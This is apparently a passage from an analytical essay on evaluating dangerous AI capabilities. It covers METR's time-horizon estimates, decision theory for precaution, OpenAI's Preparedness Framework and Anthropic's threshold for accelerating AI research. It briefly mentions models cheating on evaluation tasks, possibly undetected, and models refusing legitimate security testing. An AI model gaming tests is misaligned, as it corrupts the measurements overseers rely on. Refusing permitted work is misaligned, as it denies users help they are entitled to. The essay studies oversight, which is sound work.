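Time horizons were sensitive to METR's assumptions even without cheating. The March analysis began with a correction, because a mistake in the curve fitting had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by an amount that took up to 20% off them once METR fixed it. METR then tried other reasonable choices. For Claude Opus 4.6, they gave these estimates:

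| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

METR emphasizes that the adjustment for errors is very uncertain, but the human times are certainly noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher has to guess its length, and the longest tasks most often require such guesses. Of the 228 tasks in the suite behind these estimates, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026).

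In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the standard curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures force the curve into a gentle slope, which stays above 50% for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Whether the change makes the model look more capable therefore depends on which horizon the reader uses.

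*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of the time humans take increases. Across 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

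The trend in METR's time horizons seems more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could still raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A safety decision can rest on a disputed score if the competing estimates all lead to the same decision. If a company's policy required extra safeguards at 40 hours, all four estimates for Opus 4.6 would fall below the threshold, and the company wouldn't need to settle which was best. If the threshold were 8 hours, the standard estimate would be above it and the other three below, so the decision would depend on the choice of analysis.

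### What METR's judgement rested on

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also did not believe that the model met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based both judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. Together, the scores and the trend suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the best existing models could not automate AI research.

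This approach is sensible because the conclusion no longer depends on the rule about cheating, but it has weaknesses. The scores came from the company whose model METR was judging, and they might have included undetected cheating too. A trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump, since extrapolating from it assumes that there hasn't been one. Finally, the approach relies on the unstated premise that the other models are well short of the threshold, which becomes less safe to assume with every generation.

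OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that trends in benchmark results exaggerate what AI can do. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, METR's conclusion in June was safer than it looked, though one of the two reasons for it was less reliable.

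Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A system that fully automates research must be able to do every essential part of it, so anyone who considers designing evaluations essential can conclude that a model that can't do it can't fully automate research, whatever they think about time horizons. The test does rely on the staff's opinion of what is useful.

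### When to take precautions

Often no such evidence is available, and the decision depends on which theory is right. Suppose a company has three theories of a dangerous capability and gives them credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its new model crosses the danger threshold only under the third. Needless precaution would do 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger would do 10.

Releasing the model without precautions has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Taking precautions has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because there is a 0.8 probability that they are unnecessary. The company should therefore take precautions, even though two of the three theories, including the most plausible one, imply that the model is safe.

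The two costs are equal when the probability of danger, p, satisfies 10p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if a missed danger is r times as costly as needless precaution, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + r):

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to needless precaution | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 99 times | 1% |

This calculation assumes that precautions work perfectly when the danger is real. If they prevented only half of the harm, the expected loss with precautions would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. That is still below the expected loss of 2 without them, but the break-even probability rises to about 17%.

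It also treats each theory's verdict as certain, and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is too wide for that. If the chance that the model is over the threshold is 5% under theory 1, 10% under theory 2 and 80% under theory 3, the overall probability is 0.025 + 0.03 + 0.16, or about 22%. The decision is the same here, but it now depends a little on all three theories.

### Where do the credences come from?

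The company could survey experts, as Shiller and colleagues did for theories of consciousness, or check how well each theory has predicted results. A record of predictions is better evidence when it exists. For a catastrophe that has never happened, that record has to come from milder outcomes, and a theory that predicts which model writes better software may not predict which one could run a research programme alone.

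Small differences in credence can reverse the decision. If the break-even point is 9%, someone with 5% credence in theory 3 should release the model, and someone with 15% credence should not. Experts who disagree about what reasoning is can easily differ by that much, and it is hard to see what would show that either is wrong before the model is in use.

The losses from each kind of error are just as contestable, partly because different people bear them. The developer bears the loss from a delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If a developer counts only its own losses and judges a missed danger to be twice as bad as a delay, its break-even point is 33%. With a credence of 20% in theory 3, it will release the model without having made any error in its arithmetic.

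An evaluator can publish the break-even probability and let readers supply their own credences. A regulator can act on a conditional statement such as "Hold the model back if you think theory 3 is more than 9% likely to be right, given these losses." The regulator is then responsible for the credence, which is probably appropriate.

### Treating a level as reached

OpenAI has sometimes avoided estimating a probability. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models at the levels it calls High and Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. It explained in the system card, the safety document released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

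This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe, without first settling which theory is right. Inventing a theory that makes its model look safe doesn't help a developer, because the alarming theory stays on the list. The developer could still benefit from leaving the alarming theory off, so outsiders need to know which theories it considered.

No developer can reduce the probability of a danger to zero, so a policy that requires one to "rule out" a danger works only as well as the unstated probability at which the developer treats it as ruled out. A cut-off of 1% makes sense if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as needless precaution, and a cut-off of 20% makes sense only if it is 4 times as bad. METR made a weaker claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold. If METR had needed to rule this out, the time horizon would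 not have helped, and the conclusion would have depended entirely on the scores from OpenAI.

Precaution can also hurt users, for example when a model refuses to help people who are legitimately testing their own company's security. And a developer that treats every new model as High has less reason to find out which of them are. A High label given as a precaution does not mean the model was measured to be High. By November OpenAI was making a more definite claim about self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as determining that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

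### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic has tried to replace a judgement about capability with a measurement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for AI research in the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. The rule does not require agreement on what makes a good researcher. It also commits Anthropic to a figure in advance, and outsiders can check the result if they have the data.

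After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

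Putting a number in the rule has therefore not produced an agreed answer. An estimate of 1.9 with that interval fits either reading, and the rule as Cotra summarizes it doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. The answer also depends on the baseline. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic in August compared its research with how fast it would be moving *without* AI, and did not yet believe that it was twice as fast. A comparison with the past can give a different result. If discoveries are getting harder, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times the old rate, then research at 1.6 times the old rate is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but well short of twice as fast as in the past.

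The scale also depends on a theory. METR's estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose the best model's score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next, so the rate of progress doubles. Another scale could rank every model identically but compress the scores at the top, so that 130 becomes 125 and progress is only 1.5 times as fast. Anyone who applies the rule has to assume that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which is a claim about the measurement model.

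Even if people agreed that the rate of discovery had doubled, they could still disagree about how much the AI contributes. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, on average. Cotra reconciles this with a doubling partly by assuming that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. Under that assumption, doubling the rate of discovery takes 2² = 4 times the labour. If labour made up only a quarter of the total weight, it would take 2⁴ = 16 times.

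Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving other companies a roadmap, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

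Anthropic has also changed the rule itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its policy changes. Revising a threshold is reasonable when it turns out to have been badly set, but a company that can revise a threshold while approaching it is less constrained than a fixed number suggests.

An operationalist could reply that "dramatic acceleration" means whatever the rule picks out. That definition would settle when Anthropic's obligations begin, which is useful because a company can't wait for theorists to agree, but it would leave open how dangerous the models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats these questions separately. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees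 with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.
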